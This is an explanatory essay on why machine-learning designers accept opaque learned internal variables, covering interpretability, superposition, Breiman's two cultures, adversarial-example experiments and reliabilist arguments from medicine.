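# Why machine-learning designers accept opaque internal variables, and whether opacity is a feature or a defect

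## What an opaque internal variable is

An opaque internal variable is a quantity that a trained machine-learning model computes and relies on, but that people cannot readily match to a concept they understand. Such variables are common in neural networks, the models behind current image, speech and language systems. Designers choose the data and the general shape of the model, and an automatic procedure called training determines what the model computes between its inputs and its output. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether designers should accept opaque variables. Some think thorough testing makes up for the lack of understanding, while others think readable models would often work as well, or expect research to make the variables readable in time. People in this dispute often conflate two claims that need separate support: that designers cannot know in advance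 which variables will matter, and that the variables a machine finds must stay unreadable.

### How training produces a variable nobody chose

A model here is a formula that turns inputs into a prediction using adjustable numbers called weights. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the usual procedure. Researchers fix an architecture, meaning the number of units and the connections between them, which leaves a class of possible formulas that differ only in their weights. They also choose a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the true answer (a common choice is the squared difference). An algorithm then starts from some initial weights and repeatedly changes them to lower the average loss on the training data. Most of these algorithms are versions of gradient descent, which calculates whether a small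 increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. The researchers then test the formula on data they kept out of training. If it does badly, they change the set-up and train again.

Suppose a lender trains a very small model to predict which borrowers will default. All the numbers here are invented. The inputs are income and debt, both in thousands of dollars, and months at the current address. Between these inputs and the prediction sits one hidden quantity, *h*:

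*h* = max(0, 0.6 × debt − 0.3 × income + 0.25 × months − 4)

The "max" replaces any negative total with zero. The predicted chance of default is 4% plus 2.5 percentage points for each unit of *h*, capped at 100%. The calculation for two past applicants is as follows.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 60 |
| Debt | 30 | 20 |
| Months at address | 24 | 6 |
| Weighted sum | 18 − 12 + 6 − 4 = 8 | 12 − 18 + 1.5 − 4 = −8.5 |
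| *h* | 8 | 0 |
| Predicted chance of default | 24% | 4% |

Training, not anyone at the lender, set the weight on debt to 0.6. Suppose the weight was 0.5 earlier in training, and that A defaulted while B repaid. A's *h* is then 5 and the prediction is 16.5%, so the squared error is (1 − 0.165)², or about 0.70. Raising the weight to 0.6 lifts A's prediction to 24% and cuts the error to about 0.58. B's prediction doesn't change, because B's total stays below zero. The increase therefore lowers the total error on these two records. Other borrowers who resembled A will have repaid, and their records push the weight back down. Training ends somewhere near the weight at which these effects balance.

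The variable *h* is useful because it improves predictions. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 past loans, 100 ended in default. Without any information about the borrowers, the best single guess is a 10% chance of default for everyone, which gives a mean squared error of 0.090. Of the 700 borrowers with *h* at zero, 28 defaulted (4%); of the 300 with *h* above zero, 72 did (24%). Predicting each group's own rate reduces the error to about 0.082. This gain is modest but useful if it holds up on new borrowers.

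English has no word for what *h* measures. "Debt burden" is close but wrong, because a longer stay at the same address also raises *h*. Another borrower, who has an income of 60 and a debt of 50 and moved house this week, has an *h* of 30 − 18 + 0 − 4 = 8, exactly the same as A's. Yet A has a modest income, a moderate debt and a settled address, while the other borrower is better paid, deeper in debt and newly arrived. Time at an address may raise *h* because people who stay put often cannot afford to move, but nothing in the formula confirms this.

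The debt-to-income ratio, by contrast, is a hand-made feature that a person chose and defined before training, for a reason lenders already understood. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives a real example from psychiatry. A psychiatrist can help pick out variables such as cortical thickness from brain images and can explain the choice in psychiatric terms. When a network constructs its own intermediate quantities from the images, they may have no clear meaning to psychiatrists.

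### Why the weights of a large network do not show what it computes

A single *h* is not very opaque, since anyone can recompute it by hand. Opacity grows when a network has many such quantities in many layers. Each layer of a deep network takes weighted sums of quantities from the layer before, so a description of a later unit refers to earlier units that have no names either. An engineer can print every weight and multiplication in a network with millions of these quantities and still have no explanation of it that a person could use.

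A single unit is often the wrong thing to look at anyway. As Ratti puts it, many nodes can represent one feature, and each node helps to represent many features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning, has the example of one unit that responds to city names, date formats, fragments of programming code and proper names, depending on context. This is not necessarily a fault in training. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored: a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, that is, a pattern of activity across several units, instead of a unit of its own. ("Feature" here means any property of the input that the network represents.)

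Suppose two units represent three features, P, Q and R, with the activity patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are directions spaced evenly around a circle. A feature is read by multiplying each unit's activity by the matching number in the feature's pattern, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. If only P is present, the activities are (1, 0). P then reads as 1, and Q and R each total −0.5 and so read as 0, which is correct. If P and Q are both present, the activities add up to (0.5, 0.87), and P and Q each read as about 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works as long as few features are present at once and some error is tolerable. But someone who inspects only the first unit sees a number that goes up with P and down with Q or R, and that corresponds to none of them.

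Superposition does not account for every mixed unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of attempts to decode networks, cites a 2024 result in which units came to respond to several features even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own. Units can also be mixed without any feature being spread over several units. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) imagines a model with 100 units, in which each unit represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, and no two units share a feature. A trained network's features are usually unknown, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), and researchers in mechanistic interpretability have to estimate them from the network's activity or its weights.

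### What it means to call a model opaque

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) takes up Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification, which gives three sources of opacity: secrecy on the part of companies or states, lack of technical skill in the people affected, and a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and the way people reason. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Its documentation suggests that the calculation is simple enough to follow. The subject here is the mismatch, which would remain even if companies and states published their models and the people affected had the technical skill to study them.

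The standard philosophical definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all because of the kind of being they are. Humphreys thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque, because no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand such fast and complex computations.

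Under this definition, opacity is relative to a person, so the loan model can be opaque to the applicant and much less so to the engineer who built it. Opacity also depends on which elements count as relevant, which Humphreys left to depend on the process in question. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that the relevant elements vary with the person's role. A bank teller needs to know what the input fields and the risk score mean, while an engineer needs to know about the variables in between. Even an engineer who knows every weight may not know the relevant elements, if these are high-level patterns that do not correspond to individual weights.

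Taken literally, the definition is also very strict, since a process is opaque if even one relevant element is unknown. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, and Claus Beisbart both treat opacity as a matter of degree. For Beisbart, a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. The graded version fits internal variables better because it allows *h* to be slightly opaque and a pattern across a thousand units to be very opaque, which seems right.

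Stein and Raidl distinguish *prediction opacity*, which is ignorance of the real-world patterns that the finished formula encodes, from *learning opacity*, which is a lack of understanding of how the weights developed during training. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction for clinical systems, between inference opacity and training opacity. The loan model shows that the two kinds can occur separately. Its finished formula fits on one line, but the weight of 0.25 for months at an address came from a long series of small adjustments that depended on the initial weights. If those initial weights had made the sum negative for every borrower, *h* would have been zero for all of them. No small change to its weights would then have altered any prediction, so gradient descent would have left *h* useless.

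Stein and Raidl identify three causes of learning opacity: sensitivity to the starting weights, sensitivity to the training data, and feedback, since each adjustment depends on the results of earlier ones. Full access to the learning process removes none of them. Removing them would change how networks learn, and Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. Their conclusion is about learning and leaves open whether people can come to understand the finished formula, which is the problem an opaque internal variable poses.

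### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One way for a lender to get reasons for its decisions is to use an interpretable model, one whose calculation a person can follow. For example, the lender could assign two points if debt exceeds half of income and one point for any late payment in the past year, and refuse applicants who reach three points. A clerk can work out the decision by hand, and an applicant can dispute each step. Real credit scoring has tended to use models of this kind. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American company FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, and gave interpretability as a reason. The inputs were quantities such as the debt ratio and the number of late payments.

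Lipton also warns against assuming that whole families of models are readable. A rule list can grow so long that a compact network would be easier to follow. Even a plain weight can be misleading. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

The alternative is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate method produces afterwards. One crude method sets an input to zero and records the change in the prediction. For applicant A, setting debt to zero lowers the prediction from 24% to 4%, a drop of 20 points. Setting months at the address to zero lowers it to 9%, a drop of 15. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 35 points, although A's prediction was only 20 points above the minimum. This happens because the cut-off at zero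 makes the effect of each input depend on the others. The two drops are therefore facts about the model, but they do not describe its calculation. Cynthia Rudin, whose distinction between the two approaches Doboszewski and Elder adopt, objects that a separate explanatory model shows only one way in which the original *might* work. Lipton is less concerned, since such explanations can still be informative and the reasons people give for their own decisions do not show how their brains work either.

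### "Feature" and "defect"

Whether opacity is a feature or a defect depends largely on what the words mean. ("Feature" here means an advantage, as in software, not an input or a property of one.) In the most literal sense, opacity is a feature if somebody wants it for its own sake. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) describes banks and other institutions that could find out why a system reached its decision and choose not to tell the person affected. The motive need not be sinister. Lipton points out that borrowers can raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them any better able to repay. A lender worried about this has some reason to hide its formula. But such a lender wants to keep the formula from applicants, and gains little from a variable that its own engineers cannot read.

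Opacity can also be a side effect of something designers want. Zednik calls developers' limited influence over the weights a great advantage, because training can find subtle solutions that people would be unlikely to reach by more traditional methods, and he treats opacity as the drawback. Strictly speaking, the feature is then predictive power rather than opacity. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) is closer to this position than its title suggests, since it treats opacity as something for institutions to govern, with different explanations for developers, regulators and users.

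Opacity can also be a defect in the ordinary sense of failing to meet a requirement, which someone has to set. Müller takes his requirements from European Union data protection law, in particular informed consent and a right to explanation whose extent is disputed. A rejected loan applicant who asks why wants a justification, which "your *h* was 8" does not provide. Doboszewski and Elder discuss telescope images of black holes, where opacity wrongs no applicant, and they see little need for interpretable methods as long as other methods provide independent checks on the images. The same kind of variable can therefore be harmless in an observatory even if it is a defect in a bank. In the bank, it can be both a defect and an accepted side effect if the lender accepted the opacity to get better predictions and still owes the applicant a reason.

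## The case for learning variables that designers cannot name in advance

The usual reason for accepting opaque variables is that they help a model to predict. Written out in full, the reasoning has four steps:

1. For many tasks, nobody can list in advance the variables that matter.
2. An automatic search over a very large set of formulas can find variables that predict well.
3. The search scores formulas on their predictions and gives no credit for readability.
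4. The variables that the search finds will therefore often be unreadable.

Reading handwritten digits is a typical case. Almost anyone can tell a 4 from a 9, but few people could write a rule for doing so using only the brightness of individual pixels. The rule "a 4 is open at the top" fails for people who close their fours, and "open" would still have to be defined in terms of pixels. A designer can avoid the problem by collecting thousands of labelled digits and training a network until it makes few mistakes. The network's internal variables may or may not include something like openness, since the designer measures only the mistakes.

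Computer scientists and statisticians developed this argument over several decades, and the early texts contain parts of it without the rest.

### Turing's child machine and Samuel's checkers program

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered how to program a computer to converse like a person. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that about sixty people working at that rate might finish the job in fifty years. He suggested it would be quicker to build a simple "child machine" and teach it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

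Turing also described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and thought that a very large number of solutions would probably do so. This is close to the third step of the argument, that many different internal workings can pass if the teacher judges only behaviour. He had little evidence for any of this. He had taught one child machine a few things, but thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

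In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel described a program that learned how to weight variables he had supplied. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of these variables, such as how freely each side could move. After each of its moves, it compared its score for the earlier position with a new score from looking further ahead. If the new score was higher, the program had undervalued the earlier position, so it shifted weight towards the variables that had favoured that position.

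Samuel gave the program 38 terms, of which it used 16 at a time. At every move, the program gave a mark to the term that was doing worst. After eight marks, a term went to the bottom of a reserve list, and the term at the top replaced it. In the first series of 28 games, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. By the end, people who watched the program called it a better-than-average player. Some of the turnover came from faults in the learning procedure, which Samuel described as erratic and then revised, so it is limited evidence that he could not have ranked the terms himself.

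Samuel knew that critics would want the program to invent its own terms, and he admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory way to do it. Supplying them by hand also had limits, because he could not define some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) still relied on a "man-generated list". Samuel had by then consulted some of the best players in the world and found them "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words". A program that generated its own terms seemed as far off as it had in 1959.

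Samuel did make progress by replacing the weighted sum of terms with tables that listed combinations of values for a small group of terms, such as "good, bad, neutral, bad, bad". The program gave each combination a value according to how often it went with moves that checkers books recommended. The results from these tables became inputs to further tables. With the same 27 terms and about 180,000 book moves to learn from, the tables rated about 74% of the alternative moves below the recommended one, compared with 63% for the weighted sum (0.48 and 0.26 on Samuel's measure of agreement with the books).

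The results that passed from one table to the next were early opaque variables. Samuel had chosen which terms went into each group, but checkers players had no name for the resulting number. His two papers are therefore good evidence that experts cannot always list what matters, and some evidence that a machine can gain by building its own intermediate quantities.

### Breiman's case for algorithmic models

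In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) made a similar case for science and business. He described two cultures in statistics. Members of the larger one assume a formula for how nature produced the data, then use the data to estimate the formula's parameters. Members of the smaller one, which he put at 2% of statisticians, treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well on data they have held back. Breiman had come to the second view during thirteen years as a consultant.

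One of Breiman's projects was to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. His team had more than 450 weather variables covering seven years. They fitted large linear regressions to the first five years, kept the variables that helped, added squares and products of these, and pruned again. The forecasts gave too many false alarms, and the project failed. Breiman regretted that he could not try again with modern tools, so nobody knows whether an opaque model would have done better. The case does show that a long list of sensible variables can be of little use without a good way to combine them.

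In another project, Breiman tried to tell whether a chemical compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments into which the compound breaks. The standard methods were hard to apply because the number of measurements differed between compounds. Breiman used the known signs of chlorine to produce 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and an algorithm arranged some of them into a decision tree. The tree was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. As in Samuel's program, the machine chose from candidates that people had supplied.

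Decision trees are easy to read. Breiman showed a large one, about delays in criminal trials, to an audience of Colorado judges. One branch separated out a slow district, and he later heard a judge remark that the people there had been dragging their feet. But single trees predicted only fairly well, and Breiman got better results from a *random forest*, a collection of perhaps 100 trees that each include some random choices and vote on the answer. His error rates on held-back data were as follows.

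| Data set | Single tree (% wrong) | Forest (% wrong) | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 | 51% |
| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 | 51% |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 | 4% |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 | 28% |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 | 34% |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 | 73% |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 | 42% |
| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 | 89% |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 | 37% |
| Digits | 17.1 | 6.2 | 64% |

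Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He concluded that accuracy and simplicity conflict, and that it is soundest to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the result.

The table is evidence for searching over complicated formulas, but weaker evidence for learning variables that nobody could have named. The forests used the same named columns as the trees and were hard to read because they combined a hundred votes. The forest won on every data set, but it barely won on diabetes, and its large relative gain on the shuttle data amounts to one error instead of nine in 14,500 test cases. The comparison also includes only one kind of readable model.

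Statisticians had traditionally tried to reduce their data to a few features that contained most of the information. Breiman recommended adding features instead, even thousands of them, each of which might contain a little of it. If a data set has 30 inputs and the designer adds every product of up to four of them, the model has about 40,000 features. Nobody could say beforehand which will matter, and a formula that uses thousands of them at once is very hard to follow even though each has an exact definition.

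Breiman also argued that users can learn from an opaque model. He compared methods on records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that everyone would survive is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression on all 19 variables was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a random forest 12.3%. Breiman then scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the forest's error rose. Variables 12 and 17 stood out as important, whereas the regression had identified two different variables.

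This is a good argument for using a forest to make discoveries, though with so few patients the gap between the two methods is only about eight people. It also supports the case for readable models, because the forest helped Breiman find a very simple one. A logistic regression using only variable 12 had an error of 15.7%, lower than that of the regression with all 19 variables, and recovered about a third of the forest's advantage.

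### "The Bitter Lesson" and the 2012 ImageNet result

The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), drawing on 70 years of AI research, that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and general methods that use growing computing power, namely search and learning, overtake these programs. He attributed this to the falling price of computation, which makes vastly more of it available over a period slightly longer than a typical project.

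Not all of Sutton's examples bear on learned variables. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching very deeply, and Sutton noted that learning did not play a large part in it. His account of speech recognition is more relevant. In a competition in the 1970s, entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and performed much better. In Go, programs that learned by playing against themselves overtook those built around human understanding of the game.

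Computer vision is the best-known case. For years researchers designed features by hand, such as SIFT, which summarises the directions in which brightness changes around a point in an image. A standard test was the annual ImageNet competition, in which a program had to say which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. An error meant that none of the program's five guesses was correct. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network that learned its own features from the pixels. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry, which relied on hand-made features including SIFT.

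This was a large margin, and most researchers in the field soon changed to learned features. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had trained on additional images, but the other five would still have won with an error rate of 16.4%. The result doesn't separate the value of learned features from the value of computing power, since the network had about 60 million weights and needed graphics processors to train. Sutton would say that learned features are valuable because they can use so much computation, which hand-made features could not have done.

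Designers still contributed knowledge. Sutton says that modern vision networks keep certain kinds of invariance and the notion of convolution, which is applying the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A designer who chooses convolution assumes that an edge in one corner is the same sort of thing as an edge in another. So the historical evidence favours learning the particular variables within a general structure that people chose. That evidence is strongest for images, sound and games, where individual raw inputs have little meaning, and it comes from contests that rewarded only performance.

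### Learning from images that looked mislabelled

The history shows that learned variables can predict better than hand-made ones, but it leaves open whether people could have understood the learned ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that addresses this question more directly. An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a model get it wrong. For example, a classifier may label an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, even though the photograph still looks exactly like a dog to a person. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these errors, which many researchers had taken for a malfunction, occur because the classifier responds to *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict the right label in ordinary photographs but that a tiny change can reverse.

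They tested the idea in five stages:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on a set of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, dogs and ships.
2. For each training photograph they picked a category at random and adjusted the pixels very slightly, until the classifier assigned the photograph to that category.
3. They gave the altered photograph the new category as its label. A dog that the classifier now took for a cat went into the new data set as "cat", though it still looked like a dog.
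4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these photographs alone.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

To a person the new data set looks like photographs with random labels, and anyone who tried to learn the categories from it would do no better than chance, which is 10%. The new classifier got about 63% right. (Training on the normal photographs gives about 95%.)

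In a second, harder version of the test, Ilyas and colleagues always used the next category on the list instead of picking one at random, so every cat, for example, was labeled "deer". A model that learned from the visible content would call real cats deer and get almost everything wrong. The new classifier still got about 44% right, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also occurs in ordinary photographs of the correct category.

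This is unusually good evidence that variables can be useful for prediction and meaningless to people. It is less clear why people cannot read them. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), our eyesight may not be sharp enough, or we may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread over a whole image. In a report on the work for the technology site Synced, Cai (2019) quotes Ilyas and colleagues as calling adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon", because people decide which changes to an image are small.

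Several research groups then published comments on the experiment in the online journal *Distill*. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* reports that even the initial sceptics could not refute the result and ended up replicating and extending it. In one comment, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier could learn nothing useful. The result is therefore limited in scope, since at least some adversarial examples are simply malfunctions.

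*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) posed a more serious challenge. The original experiment used supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled images. The later study tested the same features in three kinds of self-supervised learning, where a model learns from unlabelled images, for instance by filling in hidden parts. Robust features, which survive small changes, worked nearly as well as complete natural images, but non-robust features were hardly usable. The paper calls non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning that they are useful under one way of training but largely uninformative under others.

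This doesn't overturn the 2019 finding, because the features do predict the labels of ordinary photographs, and a company that only wants labels may not care about anything else. But it weakens the more exciting interpretation, that networks had discovered general facts about the visible world that people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival account, attributing adversarial examples to superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has units. On that account, the weakness lies in how the network stores its features, and the features themselves might be ordinary.

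### How far the argument supports opacity

The claim that nobody can list the relevant variables is well supported for images, speech and board games. It is weaker for tasks such as lending, where people have studied the subject for decades and the inputs already have meanings. In either case, it is a reason to let a machine search for variables, but it does not show whether people will understand the ones the machine finds.

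Bruce Hoadley, a statistician at Fair, Isaac, the credit-scoring company now called FICO, described the company's methods in a comment printed with Breiman's paper. In a simplified example, the company starts with 24 numbers for each customer, the bills and payments of the past 12 months. It turns these into up to several thousand candidate variables and tests which ones predict missed payments. One candidate might be how many times in the last six months the customer was more than two months behind. Nobody at the company knows in advance which candidates will succeed, but all of them are readable because people defined the whole set being searched.

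Hoadley said that the resulting models were both very accurate and very interpretable, and that his company could match any forest Breiman built. Breiman thought the company was an exception. He replied that in credit rating, accuracy comes first and interpretability is "a secondary goal that can be finessed". He mentioned an investment firm that predicted with large neural networks and, to keep its clients happy, showed them simple trees fitted to the networks' outputs.

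How well variables found by a search work also depends on the conditions in which they are used. The statistician David Cox, another commentator on Breiman, accepted that a purely empirical method may be best when future cases resemble past ones, as in flood forecasting. But future cases are often different. Predicting how cancer rates would change if doctors used fewer X-rays, for example, involves conditions that the data may not contain. Cox thought such predictions became increasingly tentative without some understanding of the process, and Breiman agreed. Even in credit scoring, according to Hoadley, conditions change enough that Fair, Isaac rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months.

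The third step, that training does not reward readability, holds for the usual loss functions, such as squared error. But designers choose the loss function and can add other requirements. Fair, Isaac forced its scores to fall as certain signs of late payment increased, partly because clients and regulators wanted this. A designer could also add a penalty for each extra variable a model uses.

A search may produce a readable formula even when designers do not require one. Suppose 1,000 formulas predict about equally well, and the search is equally likely to end at any of them. If a person could follow 20 of the formulas, the search will produce a readable one 2% of the time. If a person could follow 900, it will do so 90% of the time. The argument therefore also needs the premise that most formulas that predict well are unreadable.

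For large networks this premise is plausible, and a small example shows why. Suppose a network needs to pass on two quantities, debt and income. It could give each its own unit. It could equally well give one unit their sum and the other their difference. For a borrower with a debt of 30 and an income of 40, the units would then hold 70 and −10, and the next layer could recover the debt as half of 70 − 10, and the income as half of 70 + 10. The predictions would be identical. There are infinitely many such blends and only a few arrangements in which each unit has a plain meaning, so a search that looks only at predictions has no reason to end at a plain one. (A cut-off at zero, like the one in the loan model of the previous section, rules out some blends, including this one.)

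The same example shows why opacity is likely but not necessary. The blended network has a readable equivalent that predicts exactly as well, and anyone who knew the blend could translate one into the other. Learned variables are sometimes readable without any translation. Krizhevsky and colleagues found units in the first layer of their ImageNet network that responded to edges at particular angles and to patches of colour. Nobody had specified these features, which resemble ones that researchers used to design by hand. Later layers were much harder to interpret.

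### Variables that people have no concepts for

Defenders of opaque variables argue that people can ask only for variables they understand, while the most valuable discoveries may be ones for which nobody has a concept yet. Requiring every variable to be readable would exclude those discoveries. Samuel's checkers champions, for example, relied on knowledge they could not express. Sutton makes a related point when he says that AI programs should be able to discover things as people do, not merely contain what people have already discovered.

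The rule is very restrictive if a "readable" variable has to match a concept people already have, but much less so if people only have to be able to learn what the variable means. One of Samuel's terms measured how the pieces were spread around a diagonal line through two corners of the board. He found it more or less by accident, and it had nothing to do with the usual lore of the game, but he could still define it, calculate it and explain it to others. A machine's variables could be one source of new concepts.

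The non-robust features in photographs are a harder case because people may be unable to see the patterns at all. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that no explanation of a model that relies on such features can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Here, requiring readable variables would remove useful predictors. But an attacker can reverse these predictors with an invisible change to the image, so a designer might want to remove them anyway. Ilyas and colleagues thought that making models both robust and interpretable would require designers to build human assumptions into training, which is close to the opposite of Sutton's advice.

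Brad Efron, another of Breiman's commentators, wrote that the whole point of science is to open up black boxes, understand them and build better ones. Breiman replied by defending complex models through a comparison with physics. General relativity is harder to understand than Newton's theory, and the quantum equations for a system of molecules are extremely difficult to interpret, yet physicists accept these as the best descriptions available and extract what information they can. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the intermediate quantities in a neural network come without definitions, whereas physicists wrote their equations and can say what each symbol stands for, even when they cannot solve them.

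How much accuracy a designer loses by insisting on readable variables depends on the available substitutes. In the invented loan data of the previous section, the opaque variable *h* cut the average squared error from 0.090 to 0.082. A lender might refuse to use *h* because nobody can say what it measures. If the debt-to-income ratio brought the error down to 0.083 instead, the lender would lose very little accuracy. If no readable variable got the error below 0.089, the lender would give up most of the improvement.

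## The view that tested reliability is enough

A lender that cannot say what *h* measures can still check how well it predicts. Some philosophers think enough checking makes opacity harmless. In their view, users have good grounds to rely on a system that has done well in thorough tests under real conditions of use and has beaten the alternatives. They think replacing it with a more readable but less accurate system would do more harm than good. Most of the debate is about medicine, where mistakes are serious and doctors already rely on many things they cannot explain.

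### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used examples from medicine to argue for this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They relied on evidence that patients got better. London contrasts this with structural engineering, where an expert can design a bridge from well-understood facts about loads and materials and explain each choice to the client. People who want a diagnostic system to explain itself are holding it to the engineer's standard, which much of medicine has never met.

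London also thinks that plausible explanations have done much harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. More of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work.

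If explanations are so unreliable, it makes little sense to give up accuracy to get one. Suppose 100 people in a group of 10,000 have a cancer. An opaque model finds 92 of the cases and a readable one finds 87, with the same number of false alarms. A hospital that chooses the readable model misses five more cancers. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for such losses. He adds that readable models can also mislead. One hospital model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission. That association is easy to read, but it doesn't show doctors how to keep patients from coming back.

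London limits his claim to fields where knowledge of causes is incomplete, and he asks for much more than a good test score. He thinks regulators should approve a system only for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. He also thinks developers should test it on data from varied settings, find out where it fails, compare it with standard care in trials on new patients, and keep auditing it once it is in use.

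The comparison with drugs is a little generous to models. A doctor who prescribes aspirin knows what is in the tablet, which is the same in every hospital, whereas a model's output depends on images or records that differ with the local scanner, staff and patients. A drug trial also measures what happens to people who take the drug, while a test on stored images measures only whether the model's answers match the labels. The trials on new patients that London proposes would close much of this gap, but the comparison does not yet hold for a model that has passed only the test on stored images.

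### What counts as evidence of reliability

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this view a basis in the theory of knowledge. They call it computational reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. (Most people are justified in believing what they see, though few know how eyesight works.) Durán and Jongsma imagine a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Hospital staff are justified in trusting a dose if the system is a reliable source of correct ones, and four kinds of evidence bear on whether it is:

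- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** they check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is a by-product of some simplification.
- **Track record:** they look at which designs and methods have succeeded or failed before.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the system and its results.

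Durán and Jongsma point out that the usual tools for looking inside a system are themselves algorithms. A heat map that marks the part of a skin image behind a diagnosis may leave out variables that mattered, and a doctor needs some reason to trust the map. This is a fair objection to post-hoc explanations, but it does not apply to a model simple enough to work through by hand.

Reliability in this sense requires more than accuracy, as *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) shows with the following case. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people whom courts had convicted or police wanted. The network was a success by the usual technical standards. Its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.954, where 0.5 is guessing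 and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels to check that it had not simply memorised the photographs, its accuracy fell to 48%.

Durán still considers Wu and Zhang's classifier unreliable. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted theory connects that to the curve of a person's mouth. He now sorts evidence for reliability into three kinds: technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by the wider research community. Wu and Zhang had only evidence of technical performance.

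This makes reliabilism easier to defend but less permissive. If a system needs support from existing science, reliabilism does the least to justify variables that nobody has a concept for, and these were supposed to be the main attraction of learned variables. Durán also leaves open how to weigh the different kinds of evidence when they conflict, so two people could accept his theory and still disagree about a network with excellent test results but no support from existing science.

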